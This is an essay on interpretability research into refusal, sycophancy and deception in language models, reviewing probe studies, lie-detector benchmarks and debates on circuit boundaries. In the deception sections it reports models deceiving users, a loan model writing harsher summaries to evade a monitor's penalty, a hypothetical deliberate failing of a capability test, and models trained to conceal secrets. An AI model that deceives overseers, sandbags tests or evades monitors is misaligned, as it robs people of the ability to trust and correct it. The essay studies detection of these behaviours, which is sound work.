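Interpretability researchers have several advantages over neuroscientists. They can record every activation and read every weight. They can run a prompt twice and get the same internal activity, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas an animal never repeats a trial exactly and may learn from the experiment. After an injury, other parts of a brain can gradually take over from the damaged area. In a language model, backup heads compensate for an ablated component immediately, but the weights don't change without further training. Ablation also takes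 little compute and is reversible, so researchers can test one component on hundreds of tasks rather than a few.

These advantages help most with measurement, such as testing how selective a component is or whether a circuit transfers to other prompts, and less with deciding what to look for. Jonas and Kording also had complete access, exact repetition and easy interventions, on a system far simpler than any language model, but still did not reach an understanding they considered satisfying.

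A crab has to chew and filter its food to survive, and natural selection favoured ancestors that did both well, so biologists have a reason to treat chewing as a phenomenon that doesn't depend on their experiments. Researchers who study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small lack that reason. The model learned to predict the next token of web pages, and naming the person who receives a drink was useful on only a tiny fraction of those pages. Behaviours that developers deliberately train are more like evolved ones. For instance, companies train chat models to decline certain requests, so refusal was a target of training before anyone looked for its mechanism.

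## Do refusal and sycophancy each have one mechanism?

Refusal may not have a single mechanism, even if training made it a real phenomenon. A chat model may decline a request because the request is harmful, or because the model lacks the ability or information to fulfil it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, also covers several behaviours.

Most studies of refusal and sycophancy look for a direction in the model's activations rather than a circuit. Researchers average the residual stream over examples with the behaviour, do the same for examples without it, and subtract:

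r = average with the behaviour − average without it

Researchers test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the residual stream and checking whether the behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent ones. A direction is at most part of a mechanism and, like a circuit, it depends on the contrast that researchers choose.

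### Judging harm and declining

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The two sets differ in whether the model refuses, but they may also differ in whether it classifies the request as harmful. To separate these differences, researchers also need the model's mistakes, such as Llama 3's refusal to answer the harmless question "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?"

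Suppose a model has one signal for harm and another for declining, each either 0 or 1. The table lists the harm signal first.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless request | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The usual comparison is between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. These requests differ in both harm and refusal, so the comparison can't show whether the model has a separate signal for each or only one signal. Comparing refused with answered harmful requests isolates refusal, and comparing harmful with harmless requests that the model answered isolates harm.

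Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four kinds of request to study Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat models add fixed tokens after the user's words. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more, using

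s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

where h is the activation for one request and cos is cosine similarity. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled the harmless ones it answered. The activations there reflected harm. At the end of the input the pattern reversed, though only in later layers in Llama 2, so these activations reflected whether the model would refuse.

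Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence by itself that they represent different things, because both directions came mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and a model might encode the same information differently at different positions. Steering with either direction could also cause refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, although the harmfulness direction had much less effect in the other two models.

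In a better test, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. The possible answers were "Certainly" and "No", so recognizing harm should make the model say "Certainly". Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The second is less informative, because a direction that promotes words like "No" would hide any change in the judgement.

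The model may not represent harm as a single category either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, while the refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.89. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and did not test larger models.

### Unsafe, unable or uninformed

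Three studies from 2026 compared refusals that have different causes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories, including requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too incomplete to answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. One of their templates asks how to find a phone number. Prompts with a fictional target test refusal for lack of knowledge, and prompts with a real but sensitive target test refusal for safety. Each type has a control prompt that the model should answer.

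*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares harmful requests, questions about fictional things and ambiguous questions. Each control changes only the words that give the model a reason to decline. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear.

| Study | What the refusal prompts were compared with | Similarity between kinds of refusal |
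|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Mostly one shared pool of harmless prompts | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Matched controls, with the same topics and templates for both kinds | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Matched controls, with a separate dataset for each kind | 0.09 to 0.19 |

The studies used different models and layers, but their choice of prompts probably explains some of the disagreement. Measuring each direction from the same pool of harmless prompts can make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are the sides that start at the harmless pool. They meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though the two kinds of refusal are no closer to each other than to the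 harmless prompts.

Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. They also reported the similarity at the layer where it was highest. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by what the model should do rather than by what it did. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, answered some questions about fictional things, so the direction for missing knowledge partly separates fictional things from real ones rather than declining from answering.

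Son and colleagues also report that each refusal direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity c, because the projection always equals √((1 + c) / 2), which is 0.71 even for two perpendicular directions.

Their transfer test is more informative. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The two kinds of refusal evidently share something, and Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely on it more. But the classifier trained on knowledge refusals might also have learned to recognize fictional names, which wouldn't help it identify safety refusals.

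Some of what refusals share may be their opening words. In the final layer of Son and colleagues' tuned Llama model, the common direction promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier for knowledge refusals in Qwen3-1.7B was detecting a stock opening about the model's "knowledge cutoff". But Son and colleagues' two directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, so refusals probably share more than a choice of words.

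Steering also suggests that different refusals share a step. Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts when Joad and colleagues steered it with any of their eleven directions. The wording of the refusals varied, and the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human. But when a model refuses nearly everything, differences in how strongly the directions cause refusal are hard to see. In another model, Qwen-7B-Chat, steering with the direction for incomplete requests didn't raise the refusal rate, which stayed at about 50 per cent.

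Joad and colleagues found sparse features that many kinds of refusal share, but they chose these features by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The features could therefore detect reasons for refusing rather than the decision to refuse. The labels for the most widely shared ones include harmful requests and prohibited content.

Son and colleagues call refusal a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the model commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds in its last layers. This may describe how the model words its reply, but the model must first detect the harm or missing knowledge that causes the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at an earlier token than the refusal signal, and the gap between Son and colleagues' classifiers was already present in the early layers. It seems more likely that different causes lead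 to a partly shared step of declining, after which the model words the refusal to suit the cause.

### Agreement, truth and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) separates three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who says 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

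To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples. They used one arithmetic dataset and eight factual ones. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by comparing replies that showed it with all the others.

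In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then steered three of the models. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for Qwen3-30B.

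| Direction used | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The effects were smaller on harder questions based on common misconceptions, where the model agreed with false claims in 49.8 per cent of its replies before steering. Steering with the sycophantic direction raised this rate by 2.9 percentage points, or lowered it by 4.5 when the direction was reversed, and hardly changed genuine agreement.

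These results show that the model distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. They don't show that it has a separate mechanism for each. Suppose a model has one signal for agreeing (1) or disagreeing (−1) and another for whether its answer is true (1) or false (−1). Genuine agreement is then (1, 1), sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), and the two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

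sycophantic direction = (1, −1) − (−⅓, ⅓) = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine direction = (1, 1) − (−⅓, −⅓) = (4/3, 4/3)

These directions are perpendicular, although both kinds of agreement use the same agreement signal. In early layers, before the model has computed what is true, only the first number would be nonzero, so the directions would be identical. The similarity would therefore fall from 1 to 0, much as it did in Qwen3-30B.

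The same two signals could explain the selective steering if the sycophantic direction pushes the model both to agree and to give a false answer. Agreeing with a user who is wrong does both, but when the user is right, the two effects conflict and may cancel, leaving genuine agreement unchanged. Researchers could test this by steering when the user has made no claim. If the direction includes a signal for falsehood, the model should make more mistakes even then.

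The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger, since a reply can contain either without the other and praise has its own direction from early in the network. But the steering test measured praise only by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards praise also changed one kind of agreement by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 38.8 for praise.

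Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" successfully without making these distinctions. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix, so steering with it can change all of them together. Successfully steering sycophancy or refusal with a single direction is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has a single mechanism.

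Sycophantic agreement may have more in common with other falsehoods than with praise. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in twelve models, sycophantic agreement relies on the same small set of attention heads as lying. But Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found only limited overlap between a sycophancy direction and directions for truthfulness in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). Both findings can be right, because one head can carry different information on different prompts.

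### When is one label enough?

Researchers can have good behavioural reasons for grouping different kinds of sycophancy under one label. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat open praise and subtler validation as one tendency to flatter, though they accept that praise and agreement have separable mechanisms. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three facets, and models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. This result supports using the scale to measure behaviour, but such a prompt could raise the three scores through different mechanisms.

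A single label such as "refusal" or "sycophancy" is enough for reporting how often a model refuses or flatters on a stated set of prompts, but a fix for one form of the behavior may not work on another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may agree with users for different reasons and need different fixes. A developer who reduces flattery should still test whether the model agrees with false claims.

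Developers can't assume that different forms of refusal are independent. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Training on safety first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while training on it second preserved both.

To justify treating two forms of refusal or sycophancy as one mechanism, researchers would need to find the mechanism using only one form and show that changing it affects the other as predicted. The test should work in both directions, with separate matched controls for each form and steering weak enough that differences between the forms can still show. For refusal, the prompts should also include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the two forms share only a late step, researchers can treat that step as one mechanism but should keep the causes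 that lead to it separate.

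## What would a mechanism for deception have to explain?

Suppose a user suggests that 18 − 12 is 5 and a sycophantic model agrees, although it gives the right answer when nobody suggests one. The model has said something false, but it is less clear whether it has lied or deceived the user. Anyone looking for a mechanism for deception has to settle this first, because lying and deceiving are different phenomena and may involve different parts of the model.

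### False statements, lies and deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else and intends that person to believe it. The statement can still be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, though he didn't deceive the guards about where the man was.

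To deceive someone is to deliberately cause them to have a false belief, which doesn't require lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before.

*Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers deny that a liar has to intend to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also leaves out intent, and counts a model as lying if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on the narrower concept of strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. For example, a model would be strategically deceptive if it deliberately failed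 a test of dangerous abilities so that its developers would release it.

In each row of the table, a user asks an AI assistant whether a program passed its tests. In every row except the first, the assistant wants the user to believe the program passed.

| The assistant's reply | Is it false? | Is it a lie? | Does it deceive the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", after misreading a failed result | Yes | No | No |
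| "Yes", knowing that a test failed, and the user believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes", knowing that a test failed, but the user has already seen the failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Yes", wrongly believing that a test failed | No | Yes | No |
| "Every test I ran passed", after skipping one that was likely to fail | No | No | Yes |

### What lies outside the network

The three lies in the table differ only in how the program performed and what the user knew. If the assistant had read the same test report each time, and the report was wrong in one case, the network's activations could be identical in all three. Only one of the lies deceives the user, so whether a reply is deceptive can't depend only on the network's internal state. Similarly, a lamp can damage skin in the same way as the sun, and nobody could tell from the skin alone whether the damage was sunburn.

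A mechanism for deceiving users would therefore have to include the users. Interpretability researchers can instead narrow the target to something inside the network that comes before the deception, such as a represented belief that contradicts the output, which all three lies have in common. This changes what they are explaining. It also requires separate evidence that the belief is present, because nobody can tell that from one prompt and its answer.

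The narrower target also misses the assistant that skipped a test, since everything it said was true. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception, because a deceiver has to be able to say false things knowingly. But a deceiver with that ability can still mislead without saying anything false, as Mary did in her reply to John. They also suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers, which would help more. This would catch the assistant if it lied about having skipped a test, but not if it gave another answer that was true but misleading.

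A contradiction between a model's belief and its output does not reveal the output's purpose. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, which is an instinctive response to its surroundings. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to place, because it may have learned that whining opens doors or it may be trying to make its owner think that it needs the toilet. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical.

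The same doubt arises with a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. The model could have been planning to hide its reasons or could have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely but say that only further experiments could settle the question.

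Biologists can assume that an animal wants food or safety, and use that to infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers know neither a language model's goals nor its beliefs for certain, so several combinations of the two may fit the same reply.

### Does the model have beliefs to contradict?

Even the narrow target depends on a model having beliefs that researchers can find. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods said to find them. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on activations from statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. Probes trained on other subjects, such as animals and cities, classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit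 the sun", the same probes scored only 37 to 41 per cent, below the 50 or so expected from guessing. If the word "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would have scored nearer 18 per cent, so the word may have had only a partial effect here. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

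The second method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimize

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also has a loss of zero, whether or not the sentences are true. The trained probe came close to this in one layer, where it gave an average of 0.99 to the plain sentences and 0.01 to the negated ones, and its accuracy was 57 per cent.

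Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth they agree on, and the true ones also tend to be commonly believed or to appear in textbooks. A probe could learn to detect one of these properties instead of truth. It could also extract information that the model doesn't use. Someone could accurately predict share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. These predictions would depend entirely on the uncle, but the shares he buys would show that he doesn't believe them.

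Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They reject the sceptics' argument that a system that only predicts the next token can't be keeping track of what is true, because an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Whether a model needs accurate beliefs to predict text is mostly a question for experiments. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed conditions that a belief-like representation should meet. It should be accurate where the model is in a position to know, coherent across related statements and uniform across subjects, and the model should actually use it.

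LLaMA 30B is a weak model by current standards, but the difficulty persists in newer models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and ran eight published probes on 8,916 of their responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers both came from the same persona prompt. Using the same prompt for both prevents a probe from separating them by detecting the persona, which it could do if the right answers came from an ordinary prompt.

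### Probes for instructed dishonesty

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used contrasting instructions to define what their probe should detect. As Cooney and colleagues describe the method, one system prompt encourages honesty and another encourages deception, and each comes before the opening words of a factual statement. The training data leave out the last five words of each statement, so the probe usually learns from text that isn't yet true or false. Because the difference lies in the instruction, the probe might detect an intention to deceive, but it might also detect a request for dishonesty.

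Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on other scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The researchers reported that the probe detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The threshold was supposed to let through 99 per cent of ordinary replies, judged by each reply's average score. The code instead pooled the scores of all the tokens, so long replies counted for more than short ones. Suppose 98 long replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two short replies have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. A threshold just above 0.1 lets through over 99 per cent of the tokens but only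 98 per cent of the replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

That would still be a useful signal, but it would not justify accusing a model based on one reply. If one reply in a thousand were deceptive, 100,000 replies would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 73 of them and 999 honest replies, so about 93 per cent of the replies it flagged would be honest.

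Smith and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the trading bot may not be deceiving anyone. The model may treat the prompt as a request to play a deceptive character, in which case the real user gets what they asked for. Their example is a prompt from a different honesty test, in which the model guards a secret facility under the White House and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to have written prompts from this test, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher.

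A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini believed the prompt, then calling itself Qwen was an error rather than a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

### Different reasons for lying

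*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, compares detectors on lies that differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. Some of the models lie because of a prompt, and others learned to lie in training. One of the trained models does worse on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Goldowsky-Dill's and an older detector based on unrelated follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

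The benchmark has to infer what a model believes from its behaviour in another context. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), one of the benchmark's settings counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The audit trains probes on this setting and tests them on up to three others, to see whether they detect lying in general or only the kind they were trained on.

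The labels in those other settings can be doubtful too. In an early version of one, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. A wrong letter counts as a lie. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it seem more likely that Gemma was trying to refuse within the required format than trying to fool the user. A detector that doesn't flag such a reply gets a lower score, although it may be right. Kretschmar and colleagues have since toned down the prompts.

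### Lies acquired in training

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training models to hold a secret and checking that they held it. They made 13 models from two versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind is trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly whether the user is male or female, it answers that it has no information. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. On new prompts where gender mattered only indirectly, the models built on the older Qwen acted on the secret in 60 per cent of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78 per cent.

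The researchers compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed or pressured by a prompt to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. The figures are listed first for prompted lies, then for lies learned in training.

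| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85, then 0.52 | 0.91, then 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81, then 0.65 | 0.87, then 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85, then 0.50 | 0.93, then 0.62 |

On the new prompts, Goldowsky-Dill's probe ranked lies above honest replies three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from a threshold that doesn't suit those prompts.

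The two conditions differ in what the lies are about as well as in training. To separate these effects, the researchers gave ordinary models the secret about gender in a prompt, without any training. Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they seem to be poor at detecting this sort of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training lowered its score on the trained models.

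A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates its ability, since the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Every test is therefore limited to lies that some method can expose. Smith and colleagues add that a detector tested only on such lies might respond to talk about deceiving and miss a model that deceives without putting it into words.

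Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, though the correlations between detector performance and the models' general ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody has yet shown the same for lies that models learn to tell in training.

### Signals inside Claude

Laboratories have begun to look for deception inside their own models before release, but not all the states they measure are deceptive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes trying sparse features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to put activations into words. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to noticing a test, then repeated its behavioural tests, including those for deception and sycophancy. This can reveal whether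 the model is more honest when it recognizes a test. But the experiment targets awareness of being tested, and a model can have that awareness and still tell the truth.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two further kinds of white-box analysis. Anthropic monitored activations across many transcripts from training, and separately examined overly aggressive actions and the representations behind destructive ones. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's notes on the card, the monitored concepts included deception, reward hacking and awareness of evaluation. TechRadar reported that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had described signals for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" that didn't always show in the model's responses.

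Such signals are a good reason to examine a transcript closely. But an active "concealment" feature doesn't establish that the model is concealing something. That would be a reverse inference, because the feature may also respond to text about concealment. Hiding something also isn't lying by the traditional definition, which requires a statement, so a concealment feature and a probe for false statements could both work perfectly and still give different results on the same transcript.

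In July 2026 Anthropic published another method, the Jacobian lens. Park (2026), in *Inside Claude's Hidden Mind*, calls it the first working tool for detecting deception from a model's internal states, and reports that it showed Claude silently noticing tests and fabricating data. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had already detected deception this way, so "first" is too strong. Of the two behaviours, only fabricating data could count as deception, and only if Claude presents the data as real.

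### From one kind of lie to another

If a probe trained on instructed lies also detects lies that a model learned to tell in training, the two kinds of lie share some information at the layer the probe reads. That information could be a belief that contradicts the output, a by-product of lying, or something that tends to accompany lying, such as playing a role. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a warning. Cooney and colleagues think that, on this basis, detectors could already contribute to a wider audit but could not support a confident claim about what a model believes.

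A probe's failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret. The two kinds of lie may have separate mechanisms, but the probe's threshold may also be wrong, the same belief may take a different form in the new context, or the supposed lies may be role-play or sincere mistakes. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms, but allow that strategic deception may have no dedicated component. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, without any component that represents this tactic. Deception could similarly result from general planning, in which case a probe trained on one deceptive plan might miss another.

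As with forms of refusal, researchers can test whether two kinds of lie share a mechanism by changing a component found with one kind and checking the effect on the other. For strategic deception, they would also have to vary the information the model has about what its listener knows. A mechanism for strategic deception should make the answer depend on whether the listener could be fooled, while a reflex should produce the same false answer either way.

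## Are circuit boundaries discovered or chosen?

Anyone who asks whether two kinds of lie share a mechanism assumes there is a fact about where each mechanism begins and ends. Philosophers disagree about how much the system determines those boundaries and how much researchers choose them. Two teams that report different circuits for the same task can't both be right if the boundaries are discovered, but they may have nothing to disagree about if each team chose its own.

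### What the phenomenon settles

On a realist view, a system's causal structure fixes its mechanisms. Parts affect one another whether or not anyone studies them, so the boundaries between mechanisms are facts about the system. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* describes the main difficulty with this view, which is that scientists decide what belongs to a mechanism by its relevance to a phenomenon, and they choose phenomena to suit their interests. One could conclude that scientists impose the boundaries. William Bechtel did so in 2015, writing that "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist", although he thought that treating them as bounded helps scientists explain things.

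Kaiser doubts the step is necessary. Scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but a realist can say that once they fully specify it, the boundary of its mechanism no longer depends on them. Similarly, people choose which river to ask about, but the land determines which streams drain into it. She also finds it implausible that the world contains only loose parts and activities, which seems to follow if no mechanism has a boundary. Bechtel could avoid this conclusion by limiting his claim to explanations.

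The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mixture of choice and fact perspectival realism and treats it as the default view among mechanists. Kaiser classes much the same position as realist, so part of the dispute is about words. The rest is about how cleanly systems divide into parts. Once people have chosen a phenomenon, they have little else to decide if the system's parts are clearly separate, but more if everything in the system affects everything else.

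How far the phenomenon determines a circuit's boundary also depends on how we read Glennan's law. On a weak reading, we have to name a phenomenon to identify its mechanism. On a strong reading, naming the phenomenon is also sufficient, because the causal facts then determine exactly which parts belong to the mechanism. Circuit experiments support the weak reading well, since researchers find different components when they change the contrast prompt or the score. The strong reading is harder to defend, even for a very simple network.

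### Where to stop adding edges

In a hypothetical network, nine edges run directly to the output. Their effects on the score add up to 4, and the score is 0 without them.

| Edge | Effect on the score | Running total | Faithfulness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 3.52 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 3.68 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 3.80 | 95% |
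| 7 | 0.08 | 3.88 | 97% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 3.96 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 100% |

Suppose two teams use the same prompts, score and ablation, and agree on every number in the table. One wants a faithfulness of at least 80 per cent and stops after edge 3, while the other wants 95 per cent and stops after edge 6. They disagree about whether edges 4, 5 and 6 are in the circuit, and no further measurement could show which team is right. A third team that wanted 97 per cent could add either edge 7 or edge 8 to the first six, so two equally small circuits can meet the same threshold.

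Each team's claim is still objective if it includes the threshold. Edges 1 to 3 are the smallest set that keeps 80 per cent of the score, regardless of what anyone prefers. But the phenomenon and the causal facts don't determine the threshold, so the strong reading is false if "the mechanism" means a circuit of the usual kind.

A realist can reply that all nine edges affect the score, so all nine belong to the mechanism, and each team has reported only part of it. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan suggested something similar in 2020. For them, a mechanism contains all and only the parts relevant to its phenomenon, and a description's completeness is judged against that full set of parts. On this view, the teams chose how much of the mechanism to report, but their choices did not change its boundary.

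This preserves the strong reading, but in language models the resulting boundaries would be little help in telling mechanisms apart. Nearly every component has some effect on the answer, so the mechanism for naming an indirect object would be almost the whole network, and so would the mechanism for addition.

The economist Herbert Simon offered a way to find smaller units. He pointed out that in many systems, the parts of a group interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside it, so we can draw boundaries where the interactions weaken. Kaiser objects that interaction strengths are hard to compare, and that researchers seem to need a threshold that depends on their purposes. She adds that the criterion can't exclude background conditions.

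The threshold matters more in some systems than in others, however. Suppose three edges contributed 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 to a score of 4, and ten others contributed 0.01 each. The two largest edges would account for 75 per cent of the score and the three largest for 97.5 per cent, so a team that required 80 per cent and a team that required 95 per cent would report the same circuit. Researchers can look for such a gap between large and small contributions by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes, as the MIB benchmark does. Some published circuits seem to lack one, and Wang and colleagues called their cut-off for backup heads arbitrary.

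A standard argument for expecting living things to have fairly separate parts is that an organism built this way can survive damage to one part, and evolution can alter one part without disturbing the rest. We don't know whether training favours separate parts in the same way, so we can't assume that a trained network has them.

### When two mechanisms count as one

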